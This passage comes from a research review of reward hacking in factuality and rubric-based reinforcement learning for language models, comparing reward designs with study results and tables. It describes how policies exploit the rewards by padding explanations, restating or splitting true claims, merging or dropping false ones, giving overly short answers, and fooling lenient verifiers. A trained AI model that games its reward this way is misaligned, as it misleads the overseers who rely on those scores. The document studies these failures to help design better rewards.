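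This is a weakness in verification, because the phrase changes the verdict on a text, whereas favourable decomposition changes which claims receive a verdict. Giving the verifier a human claim list therefore doesn't fix it. Such phrases also seem to work mostly on an older kind of verifier. They barely changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings when it was prompted to rate the summary directly, and the factuality rewards in the training runs described earlier also use prompted language models. However, GPT-4o-mini tended to rely on its prior knowledge when the source contradicted it.

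### Counting distinct claims during training

Researchers can log the total number of supported claims and the number of distinct ones, which excludes repeats, at regular intervals during training. If the total rises while the distinct count stays flat, the pipeline is counting the same facts more than once. For the padded Marrow biography, the total is 12 and the distinct count is 9, or 6 without the trivial claims.

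Core, the filter from Jiang and colleagues, can supply the second count. It also has an optional weight that removes claims from irrelevant sentences, which should exclude a digression on immigration law from an answer about one attorney. *TriQua* (2026), a metric that splits claims into a subject, a relation and an object with optional qualifiers, includes a deduplication step and compares results with and without it. But that comparison uses finished ChatGPT biographies, and a training run would need the comparison at every checkpoint.

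The filter also makes mistakes. Kartáč and colleagues cite a finding that Core often omits claims in medical text, so the trend in the distinct count is more informative than its level. Keeping the count out of the reward also matters, because the policy then has no direct incentive to exploit the filter.

Neither count reveals false claims left out of the list, because omitting them doesn't change the number of supported claims. Detecting these omissions still requires human-written lists of claims.

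### Corrupting one stage at a time

Finding the true reward for a long answer takes a great deal of human work. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate it exactly. Access rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's role. A language model explains a decision by citing the features behind it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations, the program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision. The true reward combines the precision and recall of the cited features, with penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

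Arunkumar and colleagues made seven kinds of faulty reward, each corrupting a single stage, such as the extraction of cited features or the scoring formula. Before training, they used specially written explanations to measure each reward's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two texts, with ties counting as one half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each reward for 150 steps, while the exact program also scored every response. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

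| Reward used in training | Selection error | True score after training | Features cited, first → last steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Cited features suffice, extras ignored | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Extraction wrong for 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 | 4.7 → 3.8 |
| Extraction wrong for 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
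| Language model as extractor | 0.090 | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when the reward did not penalise extra features. In the first sufficiency run, the faulty reward finished at 0.940 on held-out cases, while the true score fell to 0.667. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features where three settled the decision. A count of cited features caught the padding, but a length check would have missed it because the explanations got shorter, from 65 words to 57.

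Random extraction errors also did harm. At an error rate of 15% per feature, about 80% of responses contain at least one error, and the model ended below its starting score. The padding didn't appear in these runs, presumably because no way of writing makes a random error more likely. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the training updates, rewards that overrated responses did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. That suggests favourable errors deserve more attention than unfavourable ones.

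A second implementation produced the same pattern, but the effect was smaller. The sufficiency reward lowered the true score relative to exact training in all ten runs, by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original implementation. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

These experiments are much simpler than factuality training on biographies. The features come from a closed list of ten, the models are small, and nothing has to be looked up on the web. The run with a language model as extractor is the closest to using a real decomposer. It did no measurable harm, but recognising ten known features is much easier than splitting free prose into claims. The preliminary audit seems easier to apply to biographies. Researchers could write pairs of biographies with known facts and count how often a factuality reward scores the less accurate one higher.

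Researchers could also plant a fault by instructing the decomposer to drop claims in subordinate clauses, then see which of the tests above detect the problem and how soon. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, putting known biases into a judge so that they could see when a policy began to exploit them.

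### Lenient judges and incomplete rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, such as "lists at least three symptoms". A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. Unlike a claim list, a rubric is written before the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates gains due to the judge's mistakes from gains due to gaps in the rubric.

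To measure the judge's mistakes, they kept the answers and the rubric but replaced the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they calculated the weighted share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

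Looking only at credit gained during training is useful because it excludes errors that existed before training. For claim lists, evaluators could take the supported claims that appear in the trained policy's answer but not in the old policy's answer, and ask people how many belong in a reference decomposition.

In 36% of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. This is similar to a lenient verifier accepting a half-true merged claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly identical. The two models, both from OpenAI, illustrate how a second, stronger model can share the first one's weaknesses.

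To find gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers with and without it. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and far more long-winded. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and very little was for avoiding errors or padding.

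The panel consists of models, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that its members may share blind spots with the training judges. They also trained only once in each setting. But the two comparisons would suit factuality rewards well. Researchers could use human claim lists to measure the gain from faulty decomposition. People could compare whole answers, without seeing a claim list, to judge whether the rest of the gain had made the answers any better.

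## Which reward designs resist this, and what does each leave open?

Researchers have tried changing the decomposer, the weight of each claim, who or what writes the claim list, and the score's denominator. Some have removed the claim list. Each change blocks some ways of raising the score without making the response more factual, but most leave other ways open or create new ones.

### Training a better decomposer

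Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, used reinforcement learning to train small decomposers with a reward made of three scores:

- Completeness is the probability, estimated by an entailment model, that the extracted claims together support the original text.
- Correctness is the share of extracted claims that the text supports.
- Semantic entropy measures how little the claims overlap. Claims go into the same group if one entails the other, and the score is $-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C)$, where $P(C)$ is the share of claims in group $C$.

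Completeness penalises the decomposer for dropping or altering content. FIZZ's entailment filter can delete a repaired date but can't restore the original, so completeness is needed to penalise the loss. If the decomposer changes Marrow's birth year from 1871 to 1874, or softens it to "the 1870s", the claim list no longer supports the sentence and completeness falls. Semantic entropy penalises repetition. With natural logarithms, the ten-claim reference list scores 2.30, and adding three restatements of Marrow's birthplace lowers that to 2.14. Huang points out that a count of supported claims, such as DecompScore, would rise instead.

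The three scores have equal weight by default, but completeness and correctness can't exceed 1, while semantic entropy keeps growing with the number of distinct claims. If a decomposer adds ten unrelated, invented claims to the Marrow list, correctness falls from 1 to 0.5, but semantic entropy rises from 2.30 to 3.00, so the total reward goes up by 0.19. Doubling the weight on correctness would keep the padded list's reward below the original's until invented claims outnumbered faithful ones by nearly four to one.

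The entailment model behind the scores is another weak point. It was 99.1% accurate on Huang's synthetic test data but only 72.0% on MultiNLI, a standard entailment test on which four existing models scored between 81% and 94%. Its negative training examples for correctness pair a text with claims from elsewhere in the same data. They don't include subtle rewordings, such as replacing "studied" with "graduated", the paraphrase errors that matter most here.

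*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* adds feedback from the verifier. A 405-billion-parameter Llama model decomposed about 15,700 sentences, and the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 13,700 of the results. For each sentence, the model decides what is verifiable, resolves references, and identifies relations such as cause and time order before writing the claims. The relations step is meant to preserve the links between true claims.

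The researchers then trained this model with GRPO on 2,300 passages with factuality labels. The reward is the sum of three terms, each between 0 and 1. The first rewards correct formatting. The second rewards the model when the verdicts on the extracted claims combine into the right verdict on the whole passage. For the third, a judge model checks each extracted claim for faults such as missing qualifiers, unclear references and invented content.

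The trained decomposer reached an average macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy averaged over the supported and unsupported classes) of 71.75% across six test settings. The same model scored 69.76% with VeriScore's prompt and 65.51% with FActScore's. With the paper's own prompt but no training, it scored 2.58 points lower than the trained decomposer.

That is a modest gain, and the reward still misses some dropped claims. The judge checks only the claims on the list, so the third term does not penalise a dropped claim. The second term penalises a drop only if it changes the verdict on the passage. For example, the sentence stating that Marrow published her book in 1903 and that it won the Kirkwood Medal is wrong about both the date and the medal. If the decomposer drops the medal claim, the false date still makes the sentence unsupported, so the decomposer gets full credit. A policy rewarded for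 factual precision would gain from the same drop.

Both decomposers were trained on ordinary text, Huang's on Wikipedia summaries and the other mostly on chatbot answers. Neither paper trains a policy against its decomposer, so a policy could learn to favour whatever constructions the decomposer still gets wrong.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the Baichuan-M3 Team's technical report on a medical language model, shows how large the remaining errors can be in a decomposer used during policy training. Its 8-billion-parameter extractor, trained to imitate GPT-5, found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 extracted, and 45.6% of its own claims were missing from GPT-5's list. A version four times as large did little better, finding 73.0%. Some of this disagreement is probably chance, since Amatya and colleagues found that a single pipeline often produces different lists from the same response.

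Retraining the decomposer on the current policy's answers, with new human-written claim lists, would be a more direct defence. The Baichuan team does something similar with its rubrics. An agent looks for defects in high-scoring responses and drafts new criteria, which experts review. A criterion becomes active if many responses violate it and is retired once violations have nearly stopped. The same cycle could work for decomposition errors, although a retired check would have to be reinstated if the behaviour it penalised returned.

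### Merging repeats and weighting claims

Without correction, the hallucination penalty in *Baichuan-M3* would be the fraction of claims that are unsupported. The paper describes two ways a model can exploit this penalty. In "redundancy-induced dilution", the model adds true but unimportant claims to lower the fraction. In "penalty-induced conservatism", it gives short, cautious answers to avoid the penalty.

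The team's reward first groups paraphrases together and keeps one representative claim $c_k$ from each group. A claim's weight is its closest match to any sentence $s_j$ in the response:

$$w(c_k) = \max_j \cos(c_k, s_j)$$

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when an encoder model gives two texts nearly the same numerical representation. The factuality reward is

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w(c_k)\,b_k}{\sum_k w(c_k) + \varepsilon}$$

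where $b_k$ is 1 if the verifier labels the claim refuted or uncertain and 0 if it labels it supported, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

The team says this concentrates the penalty on core errors, but the formula doesn't account for the question or the importance of a claim. A short filler sentence such as "She had certain abilities" produces a claim almost identical to itself, so the claim's weight will be close to 1. A false detail in a long sentence will probably match that sentence less closely, because the sentence also contains other information, and so receive a lower weight. The weights could therefore favour the kinds of text they are meant to discourage.

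The padded Marrow biography shows how grouping and weighting differ. The last row uses illustrative weights of 0.8 for each original claim and 1 for each of the three trivial ones.

| Method | Unsupported share |
|---|---|
| Original biography | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Padded, simple count | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| Padded, paraphrases grouped | 4/13 = 0.31 |
| Padded, grouped and weighted | 3.2/11 = 0.29 |

Grouping removes the benefit of the restatements, but not of the trivial claims. Core's claim selection handles trivial claims better because it weights each claim by how surprising it is. Grouping by similarity can also hide false claims. "Born in 1871" and "born in 1874" are so similar that they could end up in one group, and if the true claim represents the group, the false one disappears. The team acknowledges that its store of past verdicts, which also relies on similarity, can confuse claims that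 differ only in dosage.

To prevent excessive caution, the team multiplies the factuality penalty by a factor that depends on the task score, a rubric score between 0 and 1. The factor is nearly 0 below a task score of 0.75 and nearly 1 above 0.95. This protects a model that is still learning the task, but it can also give a better answer a lower reward. If 40% of the weighted claims are unsupported, an answer with a task score of 0.75 gets a total reward of about 0.75, while one with a task score of 0.95 gets about 0.55. This reversal appears whenever the unsupported share is above 8%. The medical model's measured rate was about 8% or lower, so the problem hardly matters there, but it would matter a great deal for biographies like Marrow's.

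The report argues that dilution occurs but doesn't demonstrate it. Its training curves track the hallucination rate and the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but not the number of redundant claims. A falling hallucination rate can't show whether dilution occurred, because dilution would lower it too. The team observed verbose, formulaic answers in earlier training, but with a rubric reward. The evidence for conservatism is better. With a fixed penalty, the hallucination rate fell, but the HealthBench score also fell severely.

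The complete method largely avoided that loss. Compared with the same model without factuality training, the rate of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and the rate of uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%, while the HealthBench score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. GPT-5 extracted the claims for this evaluation, so errors specific to the smaller extractor used in training probably don't explain the improvement. The team tested grouping, weighting and the variable penalty together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

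### Letting the policy list its own claims

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, dispense with a separate decomposer. The policy reasons about the question and then writes a numbered list of claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. During training, the list itself is scored. If $z_k$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward for a list of $T$ claims is

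$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{T} (z_k - \epsilon) = F - \epsilon T$$

with $\epsilon$ = 0.6 in the main experiments. A correct claim earns 0.4 and an incorrect one costs 0.6, so a claim is worth including if it has more than a 60% chance of being correct.

A restated true claim earns the same $1-\epsilon$ as the original. Unlike under factual precision, the gain doesn't shrink: every repeat adds another 0.4, however accurate or long the list already is. The policy can also split its true claims and merge its false ones directly, without having to find sentences that mislead a decomposer. These are the rewards for different lists of Marrow's claims, assuming that all other requirements are met:

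| The policy's list | Correct | Incorrect | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference list | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Two false claims left out | 6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Three true claims restated | 9 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Four false claims merged into one | 6 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Every true claim restated or cut in two | 12 | 4 | 2.4 |

Liu and Wang also give a list −1 if it breaks the required format or falls below a threshold for relevance, verifiability or faithfulness to the policy's reasoning. The relevance check is much stricter than in Chen and colleagues' reward, where losing the comparison lowers the reward by only 0.1, so it should discourage long digressions. But none of the requirements bars duplicates. "Dundee was her birthplace" is relevant and verifiable, and it is faithful if the reasoning mentions Dundee. The relevance judge reads a fluent answer composed from the list, and the model composing it may remove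 the repetition first.

One worked example in their prompts lists two nearly identical claims, that most lithium-ion batteries last 300–500 charge cycles and that lithium-ion batteries last 300–500 charge cycles. The corrected version keeps both. Merging or deleting duplicates before calculating the reward would be an easy improvement.

The trained Llama-3.1-8B reached 65.9% accuracy on biographies, compared with 47.1% for Chen and colleagues' method. But Liu and Wang score their model on the claims it lists itself, and use VeriScore to extract the claims for the other methods. Their model's answers also leave out claims below a confidence threshold. The 19-point gap could therefore reflect more accurate facts, better selection of claims and a more favourable claim list.

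Most of the improvement also came before training with this reward. Teaching the model to give more accurate confidence scores raised its accuracy on biographies from 49.2% to 64.7%. The factuality reward then added only 1.2 points on biographies, and 0.4 and 1.9 points on the other two question sets. Recall against a fixed set of reference claims remained competitive with the untrained model's, so the model hadn't simply stopped giving information. But duplicate claims can raise accuracy without changing recall, and the paper doesn't count them.

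Errors can also enter after scoring, when a model writes the final answer from the selected claims. The model is instructed not to add facts, but if it joins two true claims with a false "because", the training reward does not account for the error.

### Setting the targets in advance

A reward can also specify what a good answer should contain before the policy writes anything. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two models each write a rubric of required and optional points for each question, and had a third model merge the two rubrics. If an answer covers $r_c$ of the $r_t$ required points, its coverage score is $0.8\,r_c/r_t$. Optional points can add up to 0.2, but only if the answer covers all the required points.

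Suppose the Marrow rubric has five required points and her biography covers four, for a score of 0.64. Adding three restatements of her birthplace and three trivial sentences doesn't change the score, because none of them covers the missing point and the number of required points stays at five.

Rubric coverage resists padding because only the listed points earn credit, and each earns it once. A fixed denominator alone doesn't prevent padding. VeriScore's recall also divides by a fixed number, but padding still raises it because any supported claim counts.

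A rubric doesn't penalize false statements outside its list. If the policy falsely adds that Marrow won a second medal, coverage is still 0.64, whether the statement is in a subordinate clause or stands alone. A policy with low confidence in her birth year could even give two different years, since the judge might accept one of them.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested rubric coverage alone and combined with a grounding check, which is 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise. The combined reward weights grounding at 0.5, coverage at 0.4 and winning a comparison with the untrained model's answer at 0.1. The table shows averages over four question sets.

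| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Grounding only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Rubric only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
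| Combined | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

With the rubric-only reward, which did nothing to discourage length, both models covered more of the required points but wrote far longer answers, and fewer answers were free of unsupported sentences. The added length probably explains much of that drop. If errors were independent and equally common in every sentence, going from 16 to 36 sentences would cut Qwen's share of fully supported answers from 21.4% to about 3%. The actual share was 9.7%, so the reward didn't necessarily make individual sentences less reliable.

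The combined reward improved support and coverage in both models. But its grounding check passes or fails each answer as a whole, so after the first false sentence, further ones add no penalty. When nearly every answer fails, the check also gives GRPO little difference between answers to learn from. On biographies written from memory, the trained Qwen models produced a fully supported answer less than 1% of the time.

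In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-support agent for a company's referral programme, taking coverage targets from past replies by human support staff. A separate AI agent split 2,760 of these replies into 8,680 claims and fully verified 74.8% of the claims against documents and records available to the support agent. Only verified claims became targets. The policy can't influence how a decomposer splits these replies, because they were written before training.

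The main part of their reward is

$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7c)$$

where $p$ is factual precision against the evidence the agent retrieved and $c$ is coverage of the verified claims, adjusted for whether the answer meets the customer's need. Further terms reward retrieval and penalise rule violations and excessive length.

Tests of simpler rewards show why the reward needs a precision term. When Stoianov and colleagues rewarded coverage alone, a judge flagged 76.7% of the agent's text answers for hallucinations, even though every target was a verified claim. Rewarding precision alone lowered the rate to 24.8%, but those answers addressed the customer's need less often. The final reward lowered it to 8.6%, compared with 13.6% for a model fine-tuned on another model's successful conversations. Human assessors also examined 800 live conversations per model and found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the final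 agent's answers and 5.0% of the fine-tuned model's. These assessments are unusually good evidence of a real improvement because they didn't depend on the decomposer used in training.

Padding and decomposition errors can still raise the reward somewhat under this formula, because $p$ depends on the claims extracted from the agent's own answer. If coverage is 0.5 and padding raises precision from 0.60 to 0.75, this part of the reward rises from 0.39 to 0.49. Narrow questions, checks written from assessors' feedback and a length penalty may have made this weakness hard to exploit in customer support, but an open-ended biography gives the agent much more room to do so.

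### Judging the response as a whole

If a verifier reads the complete response and gives one verdict, no claim can be dropped during extraction, and splitting a true claim in two can't raise a count. If the verdict is all-or-nothing, padding also can't compensate for a known error. The verifier can at least see relations that a claim list leaves out, such as the order of events.

But the verifier still has to find the false statements, and it may overlook a wrong date in the middle of a long page. This affects the reward in the same way as a claim dropped by a decomposer, except that there is no list of claims to inspect afterwards. Some of the loopholes for unverifiable statements also remain. The judge in Wang and colleagues' grounding check labels each sentence in context, without extracting smaller claims, and one of its labels is for sentences that need no factual support. "Her years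 at the girls' school in Leith were her happiest" could receive that label, and its false implication that she taught there would then pass the check.

A judge of whole responses may also respond to style, as the verifier did in the rating-based variant of Binary RAR. Stoianov and colleagues saw a related problem when they added a reward for matching the content and presentation of staff replies. A judge calibrated against human preferences chose the resulting agent's answers over the final agent's in 74.2% of comparisons that weren't ties. But 23.5% of the resulting agent's text answers contained hallucinations, and it closed 78.6% of conversations without human help, compared with 84.4% for the final agent.

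The all-or-nothing verdict strongly favours short answers, because every extra sentence is another chance to fail. In Wang and colleagues' early runs, which rewarded only grounding, the DeepSeek model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers added a penalty for very short answers.

Even with that penalty, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank from an average of 19.4 factual sentences to 8.6. If errors were again independent and equally likely in every sentence, shortening alone would raise its share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to about 50%, close to the 51.2% it reached. For Qwen, shortening would account for a little over half of the improvement. These are rough calculations from averages, but they suggest that the improvement came more from shorter answers than from better accuracy. Qwen's win rate on creative-writing prompts, which the training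 didn't target, fell by about half, from 20.8% to 10.8%.

### Comparing the designs

Coverage targets combined with a factuality check have the best evidence from training, but neither of the two studies measured decomposition errors before and after training. Some remedies could also be combined. Removing duplicate claims would improve any reward that counts claims, and adding a fixed list of targets to whole-response judging would counter its pressure towards short answers.

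| Design | Errors addressed | Errors left | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better decomposer (Huang; *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*) | Many drops, paraphrases and poorly sized claims | Filler; constructions that ordinary text rarely contains | No policy trained against either decomposer |
| Grouped and weighted claims (*Baichuan-M3*) | Restatements | Filler; false details in long sentences; different facts in similar words | Hallucinations fell by almost half with little loss of quality; redundant claims not counted |
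| Claims listed by the policy, with a cost for each (Liu and Wang) | Errors by a separate decomposer | Restatements; splits and merges chosen by the policy; false links in the final answer | Higher accuracy, mostly from earlier training stages; duplicates not counted |
| Rubric coverage plus grounding check (Wang and colleagues) | Credit for padding; missing content | False statements after the first; errors the judge overlooks | More coverage and more fully supported answers than before training |
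| Coverage of verified reference claims, multiplied by precision (Stoianov and colleagues) | Missing content; unsupported targets | Padding and decomposition errors that affect precision | Human assessors found far fewer unsupported claims than with fine-tuning |
| Whole-response verdict (Binary RAR; grounding check alone) | All errors in the claim list; padding to offset known errors | Small errors; style bias; short answers | More accurate answers, but shorter, and with less coverage when grounding was the only reward |
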